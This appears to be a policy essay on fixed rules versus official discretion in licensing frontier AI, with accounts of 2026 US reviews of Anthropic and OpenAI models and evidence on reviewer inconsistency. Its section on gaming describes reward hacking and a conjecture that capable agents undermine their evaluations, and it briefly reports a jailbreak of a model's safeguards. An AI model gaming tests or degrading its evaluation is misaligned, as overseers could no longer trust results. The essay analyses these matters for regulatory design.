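Drafters of fixed requirements must guess what future models will be able to do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that frontier AI regulation start mostly with high-level principles, such as that systems should be safe and secure. They also recommend that regulators and outside parties closely watch how developers comply. They think regulation should probably become more specific over time.

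Their recommendation depends on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still immature. They also assume that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since it is often easier to recognise a good plan than to specify one. They say a more rule-heavy approach may be better if these assumptions are wrong.

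The main objection is that an official can't take account of a danger nobody knows about, however much discretion she has. Judgement helps with dangers that come to light after the drafters finish the list or that the application reveals. This is a big advantage over a list that Congress wrote five years ago, but a small one over a list that an agency revises every few months. Diver points out, though, that amending a rule takes work and that the old version does harm in the meantime.

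Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They use this as a reason not to have regulators write detailed rules, but it is also a reason to doubt regulators' judgement of individual cases. The proposal therefore needs the close oversight and quick expansion of the regulator's capacity that they recommend.

Some lists omit dangers that their drafters could have foreseen. S. 5616, for example, left out loss of control, although the model bill had already covered self-replication. An open criterion would have let the official consider this danger, but so would adding it to the Senate bill's list.

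An agency can also keep its fixed list but let officials refuse a permit because of a serious danger that isn't on it, as long as they name the danger. Most applicants could still predict the result, and the agency would learn what to add to the list.

#### Passing the test without being safe

The gaming argument is based on Goodhart's law. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies it to regulation, people who have to meet a specific metric work towards the metric and lose sight of the intended outcome.

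Suppose the agency tests protection against misuse with 500 known questions about pathogens, all in English. System B's developer could train the model to refuse those questions and raise its score from 2 to 8 within a week, while the model still helped anyone who asked in Portuguese. The developer might do this without intending to cheat, because it has a limited number of safety engineers and an hour of their work on the 500 questions improves the application more than an hour on anything else.

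Theoretical work on AI agents describes the same mechanism. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), an agent under a fixed evaluation shifts effort from the qualities the evaluation omits to those it covers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that strong pressure on an incomplete measure can sacrifice a great deal of what it omits for a tiny improvement in the score. The standard example is an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

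Neither paper studied companies that apply for permits, and these companies differ in one important way from an agent that maximises a score. The agent always gains from a higher score, whereas a developer gains nothing from points above the pass mark. The pressure on a developer is therefore strongest just below the pass mark, where an easy trick can change the result.

The obvious reply is to write better tests. A requirement can be fixed while the questions stay secret and change every time, as in a school exam. The agency can also test more things, such as other languages and longer conversations. Kaplow (1997) notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that people devise schemes to get round simple commands and that lawmakers may have to respond with more complex ones. More complex requirements are less accessible, but they don't require discretion.

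A developer can also game an official's judgement. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* conjectures that a sufficiently capable agent will start to undermine its evaluation by producing outputs that are harder to assess. If so, improving the evaluation may not help, because the agent can degrade it faster than anyone can repair it. A developer could do something similar to an official by sending her 4,000 pages of safety documents and hiring consultants who know which arguments impress her. Better tests therefore answer most of the gaming argument, but judgement still has an advantage, because an official who discovers the Portuguese answers can refuse the permit even though the model passed.

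#### Rules made for the worst applicant

Suppose twenty developers apply for permits and one intends to hide its test results. The agency can stop it by requiring six months of outside testing for everyone, but then the nineteen honest developers lose a combined 114 months. If an official could pick out the dishonest developer, she could spare the rest. Even if she wrongly held up three honest developers, they would lose only 18 months in total.

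This assumes that she catches the dishonest developer. If she misses that developer one time in five, the others save a lot of time, but there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model is released. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is. It also depends on whether officials can tell good applicants from bad ones, which is the weakest part of the argument.

Pilots are again a useful comparison because the retirement age of 60 was a real US rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration adopted in 1959. The agency admitted that the available data didn't identify a precise age at which flying became unsafe. It could grant exemptions but turned down every petition. After the courts upheld the rule and the pilots' union lobbied for years, Congress ordered a medical study. The panel looked at a wide range of medical and simulator tests and found none that predicted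 a pilot's decline accurately enough to replace the age limit.

Diver concluded that the agency was justified in keeping the rule for the time being. Judging each pilot separately would have allowed many competent people to fly, but it would also have exposed passengers to some pilots with problems no examiner could detect. He describes the choice as one between the errors of a precise criterion that draws the line in the wrong place and the errors officials make when they misapply a vague one. Bad faith in a company is presumably even harder to test for than failing health in a pilot, so a blunt requirement for everyone may be the best an AI agency can do.

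Unforeseen dangers and gaming are reasons to let an official refuse a developer that has met every fixed requirement. Only the risk that the requirements are too strict is a reason to let her approve a developer that has missed one. A legislature could therefore allow her to refuse permits but not to make exceptions. System B would then have to stay off the market until its developer fixed the misuse problem, even though vetted users might have used it safely.

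### When it pays to settle the content in advance

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between fixed requirements and open criteria mainly as a question of when to work out what the law requires. A fixed requirement usually costs more to create, because the government has to do the research and settle the arguments before anyone applies. An open criterion tends to cost more to use, because people have to work out what it means for them, often with expensive advice, and then an official has to work it out again.

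The drafting cost arises once and the cost of finding out arises in every case, so frequency is crucial. Suppose that a fixed requirement costs D more to draft than an open criterion and saves c on each application. If n applications arrive before the requirement goes out of date, it pays for itself when

n × c > D

If drafting a fixed requirement costs an extra $12 million and makes each application $400,000 cheaper, the agency needs more than 30 applications to come out ahead. If ten arrive every year and the requirement stays useful for five years, it saves $20 million and is worth drafting. If new models make it obsolete after a year, it saves only $4 million. Few applicants and fast change both weaken the case for drafting a requirement, because they reduce the number of applications it covers.

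This calculation leaves out people's behaviour. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out in advance what it requires. A developer that knows what level of protection against misuse it needs can build that in from the start, while one that has to guess may spend the money on the wrong safeguard. The calculation also leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which for frontier models could be far larger than anyone's legal bills.

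Politics also makes precise rules harder to draft. Diver expects legislatures and other collective bodies to prefer open wording because members then have less to agree on, especially if a smaller group will work out the details afterwards. This may partly explain the open wording of S. 5616. Five senators could agree on "sufficient" safeguards much more easily than on a test score, and a single Under Secretary would have decided what "sufficient" meant.

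Kaplow also distinguishes when a requirement's content is decided from how detailed the requirement is. The simple age limit for pilots and the complicated medical tables are both fixed in advance. The model bill's list of deployment factors is detailed, but officials would decide most of its content when they ruled on an application.

### Few applicants and fast change

Diver finds that licensing criteria tend to be vaguer than prohibitions and thinks there are good reasons for this. Licensing officials have to predict how a complicated activity will turn out, which is hard to do with a simple requirement, and applications are fairly rare. He expects more precise criteria where an agency makes many decisions that each matter little to society, as with driving licences.

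The best parallel to AI among his cases is how the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal official, chartered national banks. Before 1976 the Comptroller published an unweighted list of five factors: the proposed bank's capital, its earning prospects, the needs of the community, the character of the people involved and the ability of its managers. Because Comptrollers gave little or no explanation for their decisions, applicants couldn't learn much from earlier cases either.

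The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, generally favours precise criteria and urged the banking agencies in 1975 to state theirs in detail. The next year the Comptroller published a longer list with a few fixed requirements, such as $1 million in minimum capital. A Senate committee later complained that the vague criteria exposed the process to charges of favouritism, but in 1980 a revised version replaced the fixed requirements with phrases such as "sufficient" capital.

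Applicants' chances changed much faster than the published criteria. The Comptroller approved 18% of applications in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. By Diver's account, approval became easier well before the 1980 statement announcing the change, so the published factors would have badly misled an applicant who relied on them.

Diver nevertheless defends the Comptroller's vagueness. Whether a new bank would fail, or cause another to fail, depended on widely varying local conditions, and the agency's own economists had made discouraging progress with more rigorous models. About 120 formal applications arrived each year, a small central office handled them informally, and a rejected applicant could try again or apply to a state. He also thinks encouraging compliance hardly matters here, because the criteria are only meant to select suitable banks, not to change anyone's behaviour.

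Much of this applies to frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train such models, the predictions are at least as hard, and a single office would probably decide. The case for open criteria is stronger still because AI changes fast, and a detailed requirement may not last long enough to justify the work of drafting it.

But clear criteria are more useful for AI than they were for banks, because an AI permit is supposed to change what developers do. A developer can redesign a model much more easily than a group of investors can change the local economy. A developer that fails to get a federal permit also can't apply to a state agency instead, and its model may be out of date if it reapplies after six months.

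A few applicants can still file many applications. Under the model bill, one model with two substantial updates could require ten permits. Twelve such models a year would produce 120 applications, as many as the Comptroller handled. Most would raise the same questions, such as whether an update is substantial enough to need a new permit. A fixed requirement for that question would soon save more work than it took to draft. Whether an unusually capable new model is safe to release is a rarer question, and the answer may depend on things nobody had thought of when the last one came out.

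The agency can therefore use different methods for different parts of the decision, and Schuett and colleagues expect the right level of detail to vary between requirements. Protection against theft resembles ordinary computer security, so the agency could set a minimum for it early on. Evidence of alignment will probably need judgement for longer. The Comptroller dropped his few fixed requirements within four years of introducing them, which is a reason to doubt that criteria become more precise by themselves. If Congress wants an AI agency to move from judgement towards fixed requirements, it should probably set a deadline.

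## Kinds of vagueness, and the US model reviews of 2026

An agency that wants to move from judgement towards fixed requirements first has to find out what applicants can't predict, and why. A criterion is vague if a competent applicant can't tell in advance what would satisfy it. Criteria can be vague in at least five ways, each with its own remedy.

| Kind of vagueness | Example | Cure |
|---|---|---|
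| Undefined term | "Unacceptable risks" in Amodei's proposal | A definition, or worked examples |
| Listed factors without weights | The deployment factors in the 2024 model bill | Weights, or at least an order of importance |
| No pass mark | "Sufficient" safeguards in S. 5616 | A required score or level |
| Unclear coverage | "AI company" in Jayapal's framework | An exact trigger threshold, or a quick answer to anyone who asks |
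| Unpublished criteria | The looser policy that the Comptroller followed before announcing it in 1980 | Publication |

Removing one kind of vagueness may not help a particular applicant. System A scored 6 on every factor, so its developer only needs to know the pass mark. System B's developer also needs to know the weights, because the system has a low misuse score.

Unclear coverage also affects companies that never apply. A company may hold back a harmless product because it wrongly thinks it needs a permit, or commit a crime because it wrongly thinks it doesn't.

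An official who applies unpublished criteria may know exactly what she requires and may treat every applicant alike. A judge or a congressional committee with access to the criteria could check whether she does. Applicants still have to guess what she requires unless the agency shows them the criteria in private, and even then the public has to trust the agency.

### India's "under-tested" models

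On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent internet platforms an advisory asking them to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were "under-testing" or "unreliable". The ministry defined neither term. All language models make things up sometimes, so a cautious lawyer could have called every one of them unreliable. Developers also keep testing their models after release, so "under-testing" excluded few models.

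It was also unclear which companies the advisory covered. A few days later Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the department, explained on social media that only large platforms needed permission and start-ups did not. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement. The ministry asked companies to label "under-tested" models as possibly unreliable, though that term is only slightly clearer than the earlier wording.

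The undefined words caused much less harm in the second version. A company that isn't sure whether its chatbot counts as unreliable can add the label anyway, at almost no cost. Under the first version, it would have had to keep the chatbot off the Indian market until an official replied. Undefined terms are therefore a bigger problem in permit regimes than in labelling or reporting regimes.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

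President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about protecting government computers, but section 3 deals with new AI models. It gave a group of departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would then decide whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

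The departments also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developers and the government would choose together.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This restricts the government less than it seems to. As the law and policy website Just Security pointed out, an executive order can't create a permit requirement without some basis in statute, so the president was mostly declining a power he didn't have. The disclaimer also covers only section 3, so it doesn't take away any power that an agency already has under another law.

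A developer that read the order on 2 June could learn that the government cared mainly about cyber capabilities, wanted about a month with each model, and would have the NSA decide who was covered. But nobody had set the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the matters Congress might want to look into. It also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out.

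### How an export control stopped a domestic release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after the order. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that use it to find and fix security holes.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence from his department. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by NewsTimes (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first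 known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the legal part of how an export control, which is supposed to regulate what leaves the country, could take a model away from Americans. The department can confidentially notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a specific kind of export. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter therefore covered a Canadian student in Boston as well as a customer in Toronto, though it didn't cover foreigners with permanent residence.

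The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. Even a company that knew its direct customers would have had trouble complying. An American bank might have a coding tool that sends requests to Fable 5 automatically, and some of the bank's programmers are probably foreign nationals. The same kind of order would force the shutdown of almost any model that people use over the internet, as long as the developer doesn't check users' nationality.

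The weak point in the legal argument is the word "release". Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. But the regulations exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

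### What is known of the grounds

The department hasn't published its evidence. In his letter, Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but didn't say what those users could do with the models, or why a rule about them should apply to Canadians.

Most of what outsiders know about the concern comes from Anthropic. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

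Anthropic says this was routine defensive work, and it tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic chose and ran the tests, and it had an interest in the result.

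Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the same department, is responsible for them. S&P Global's report on the hearing (2026) also records his admission that no other department reviewed the order. Ordinary export licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter doesn't have to.

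Another developer could learn from this that testing a model before launch does not protect it from being withdrawn afterwards. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before its release. The developer could also learn that one report of a bypass may be enough to take a model off the market, but not how serious the bypass must be.

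Anthropic said that if the government applied the same criterion to everyone, new releases would essentially stop, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. This is true if the criterion was "no bypasses at all". But the government may have meant a narrower criterion that would not have affected most of the industry, such as no bypasses in a model whose unprotected version is as dangerous as Mythos 5.

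Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They wanted to know whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all in the same way, what would persuade it to lift the restriction, and who in the administration would decide. An applicant in an ordinary permit system would know most of the answers before applying.

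### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he didn't define the risks or identify the safeguards. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed.

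Fable 5 stayed off the market, although it was the better protected of the two. This makes sense if the department was mainly worried about who would have access to the model, since it could vet a list of organisations but not the general public. A developer could reasonably have concluded that a release to vetted customers would be approved sooner than a public one, but it would still have had to guess what makes a customer acceptable.

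Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. In his letter, which Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes, he mentions three commitments Anthropic had made: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The second is very broad, because it covers models that don't exist yet and doesn't specify what working with the government on a release involves.

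Anthropic had also trained a new classifier for Fable 5, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it now stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why only the old ones justified a worldwide ban.

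The company also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lend them technical staff, and set aside computing power for government tests. A rival that wanted to avoid the same trouble couldn't tell which steps had mattered. The classifier alone might have been enough, or the department might have accepted the old safeguards in return for the promises. The cautious response is to copy everything, including steps that may have had no effect on the decision.

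### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI complied on 26 June and started with about 20 companies. It wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved them. Government approval would make the arrangement a permit rather than a reporting duty. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, seems to have seen it as a permit. He said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just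 don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

By then OpenAI had been previewing the model with officials for about a month, roughly the period the executive order suggests. It had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. A developer could therefore follow the voluntary procedure fairly closely and still face limits that nobody had mentioned at the start.

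CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The order doesn't mention CAISI, so anyone who had planned from its text would not have expected this. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would launch the model publicly two days later, and it did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official objected to the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" because companies alone make release decisions. But a week earlier, Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reported for CNN, Lutnick had written on social media that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

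Both officials may be right about the law. Anthropic needed a licence because Lutnick had ordered it to get one. Nobody sent OpenAI such an order, so it was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It may not have been free in practice, because it had watched the government shut down a competitor's best models two weeks earlier. At the July hearing Kessler said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's procedure. A developer that hears this will probably wait for approval even if no statute requires it.

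GPT-5.6 is still the most useful precedent of the summer, because OpenAI published some of what the model could do. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't build a complete working attack on its own. It was generally released 13 days after the preview began. A developer with similar results could hope for similar treatment, but would be relying on OpenAI's description of the model and on a guess about the government's reasons.

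### The framework that stayed secret

The executive order's deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in late July how the reviews would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary. A published framework could have settled all three questions.

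On 3 August the White House said the framework was finished but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) discussed which models it covers and who has access to it. No report of its publication seems to have appeared since.

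The framework is separate from the White House Accord of 29 September, the voluntary agreement under which six companies will hire outside auditors. The Accord is public, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is only one page long. A developer can learn from it what kind of auditor to hire, but not what the government would want to see before a launch.

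### The reviews and the five kinds of vagueness

The reviews contain several undefined terms. The order left the definition of "covered frontier model" for later, and neither "trusted partners" nor "diversion risks" is explained. Officials may have defined all three in the framework, but people without access to it can't check those definitions.

The government hasn't published a list of factors, so there are no weights to look for. The closest thing to a public rubric is a draft by Anthropic, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On the first question the Amazon technique would score very low if Anthropic's tests are right. This would give officials and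 companies a common language, but the published draft has no weights or cut-offs. Suppose each question gets up to 10 points. A jailbreak that scores 9 on the first two questions and 1 on the others has the same average as one that scores 5 on everything. The first is a powerful technique that few people can use, at least for now, and the second is a moderate problem that many people could cause. Officials would probably want to treat them differently. (Anthropic calls the draft a work in progress.)

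There is no public pass mark either. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases and the government lifted the controls, but outsiders don't know whether 95% would have been enough. The figure also covers only one known technique, not jailbreaks in general, so another developer couldn't use it as a target.

It was unclear throughout which models were covered. Lutnick's first letter named two models, although Anthropic found that several others could do what had caused the alarm. The limits on GPT-5.6 covered all three versions, including the mid-priced Terra, which OpenAI describes as about as capable as GPT-5.5, a model the public could already use. OpenAI may have wanted to launch the three together, but if the government asked for limits on all of them, capability can't have been the only test.

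Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge, because the framework might contain precise definitions, weights and an exact score at which a model counts as covered. Some secrecy is justified. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses most worry the government. But this only justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold. The government could still publish the definitions, the deadlines, the name of the official who decides and a rough description of the capabilities that lead to a review.

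On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce published draft criteria for export licences. Its Announcement 48 would add 40 technologies, several of them in AI, to the country's export control list. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three tests. The first two are exact: at least 10²⁶ training operations, or at least two trillion parameters. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first figure by 20 October, and only four exceeded the second. The third is a "global leading" level of capability, which means a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The ministry doesn't say whose rankings count, so this test could cover a great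 many models. A Chinese developer can therefore be sure that it needs a licence for a model with more than two trillion parameters, but it can't be as sure that a smaller model is exempt. Developers had a month to comment on the draft, although they had to start registering exports immediately. American developers had no chance to comment on the June letter. US officials discussed the August framework with OpenAI and Anthropic while designing it, but didn't publish a draft for public comment. The two systems aren't fully comparable, because China's draft covers exports and doesn't stop a company from releasing a model at home. A company that knows it needs a licence also can't tell from the thresholds whether it will get one.

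### The security case and its critics

The government had reasons to act quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and the company had made it available to hundreds of millions of people. If somebody found a way to bypass those safeguards, criminals could use the method within hours. Writing a regulation takes months, and explaining the bypass in the first letter might have shown attackers where to look. Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

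This argument justifies the speed of the first order better than the silence that followed. Once Anthropic had blocked the technique and the government had lifted the controls, describing what had worried officials would have helped attackers much less. The department could at least have said whether it disagreed with Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things. The public has Anthropic's test results, but only the department's assurance that it ran its own tests.

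In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts part of the security case, conceding that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that the president now controls, without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy, what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets access. He argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He worries that officials could use such a power to reward friends and punish critics. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

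His think tank is liberal and often criticises Trump, but he isn't alone in calling the arrangement a licensing regime. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, described the executive order in similar terms and cited the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, makes the most direct complaint about criteria. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". "Regularly" overstates the cases described here, in which the government forced one company to withdraw two models for less than three weeks and persuaded another to delay a general release by about two weeks. But ARI is right that the criteria were unspecified, because even a reader who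 trusts the officials completely couldn't write down what they required.

The group proposes published minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and would let the government keep an emergency power to intervene against dangers that the requirements miss. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under that rule, Lutnick would have had until the evening of Monday 15 June to take his evidence about Fable 5 to a judge. "Severe harm" is still an open criterion, and the judge might well have agreed with him. But Lutnick would have had to state his reasons by then, and Anthropic could have shown the court its tests on the other models.

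## How predictable holistic decisions are and what uncertainty costs

If a developer can't tell whether it will get a permit, officials may disagree with each other, so that the result depends on which official reviews the application. Or officials may agree on what they want, but the developer doesn't know what that is, as may have happened with Fable 5 in June 2026.

Researchers can measure disagreement between officials by giving the same application to two panels. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI permits, so the evidence comes from research grants, conference papers, asylum claims and nursing homes.

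### Same application, different panel

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks reviewers to score applications for medical research grants from 1 (best) to 9 on a rubric of five criteria, such as innovation and the researchers' qualifications. Reviewers also give each application an overall score on the same scale. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied this procedure with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

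*Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was internally consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers who found the same three flaws might therefore give a 2 and a 5. An agency could probably reduce this disagreement by publishing examples of what deserves each score.

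Discussion makes the members of a panel agree more with each other, but it doesn't seem to make separate panels agree. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, set up four mock NIH panels of 8 to 12 experienced reviewers, who worked from the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. They measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 when people agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. After discussion, agreement within panels rose from 0.09 to 0.67, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

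One application shows how this happened. Two panels each started with an average score of 3. In one, the three main reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very high score. All three moved to 5. That panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 to 90, while the other panel's was 30. Only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel, so the exact coefficients don't mean much. But the mechanism is easy to believe, since each panel develops its own sense of what the numbers mean.

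This is a problem for the 2024 model bill, which would give each AI permit application to three randomly chosen judges. Even when a panel is unanimous, its members may be using a scale that other panels don't use.

A larger experiment took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how the organisers sent 10% of the papers submitted in 2021 to two independent committees, without telling either committee. The experiment covered 882 papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7% of the papers, so if both had chosen at random they would have disagreed on

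2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%

The committees did better than a lottery, but each still rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 24 cases the committees were each unanimous but reached opposite conclusions. The organisers of the 2014 conference had run the first experiment of this kind, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits that experiment.

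Reviewers disagree most about applications close to the cutoff. At NeurIPS, the disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if one excludes decisions that a committee had marked as able to go either way. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the best ones, and that expertise made almost no difference. The NIH experiments therefore understate how often reviewers would agree on a pool that included some hopeless applications, because every project reviewed eventually won funding.

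Officials would presumably agree to permit a harmless weather model and to refuse a model that readily designs pathogens. But the few companies that train frontier models hire from the same small group of people and use similar safeguards, so their applications may be about equally strong. If the threshold for approval is close to that level, the decisions could be as erratic as those about the better grant applications.

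NeurIPS reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the flags partly reflected what was in the papers. Still, an agency that relies on individual officials to notice which models need a closer look should expect them to miss many of those models.

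Grants and conference places are scarce, so reviewers have to compare applicants with each other. Asylum decisions are closer to permit decisions in this respect, because officials can approve everyone who qualifies. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that the outcome of a US asylum case apparently depends largely on which official decides it. Clerks often assign cases at random, so officials in the same office should get similar cases on average, and large differences between their approval rates are hard to attribute to the applicants. The chance of winning also varied strongly with the judge's gender and previous work, and with whether the applicant had a lawyer.

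*Refugee Roulette* rejects quotas for judges and recommends better training and stronger, more independent appeals. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* covers a response by the immigration lawyer Stephen Legomsky, who thinks people sometimes have to live with the inconsistency. An AI agency would have to measure its own inconsistency by sending some applications to two panels, as NeurIPS did, because a judge who hears only four cases a year has no meaningful approval rate.

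Choosing better reviewers may not help much either. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian research funders and tested whether factors such as reviewers' experience and expertise were associated with disagreement. Several were, but most of the effects were small.

### Thirty-one criteria against five hundred

Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, concluded that Australian nursing-home inspectors were much more consistent than American ones, even though Australia's criteria were so broad that critics called them "motherhood statements". When the Braithwaites began comparing inspection in several countries in 1987, they favoured detailed requirements over open criteria and were rather embarrassed by the Australian approach.

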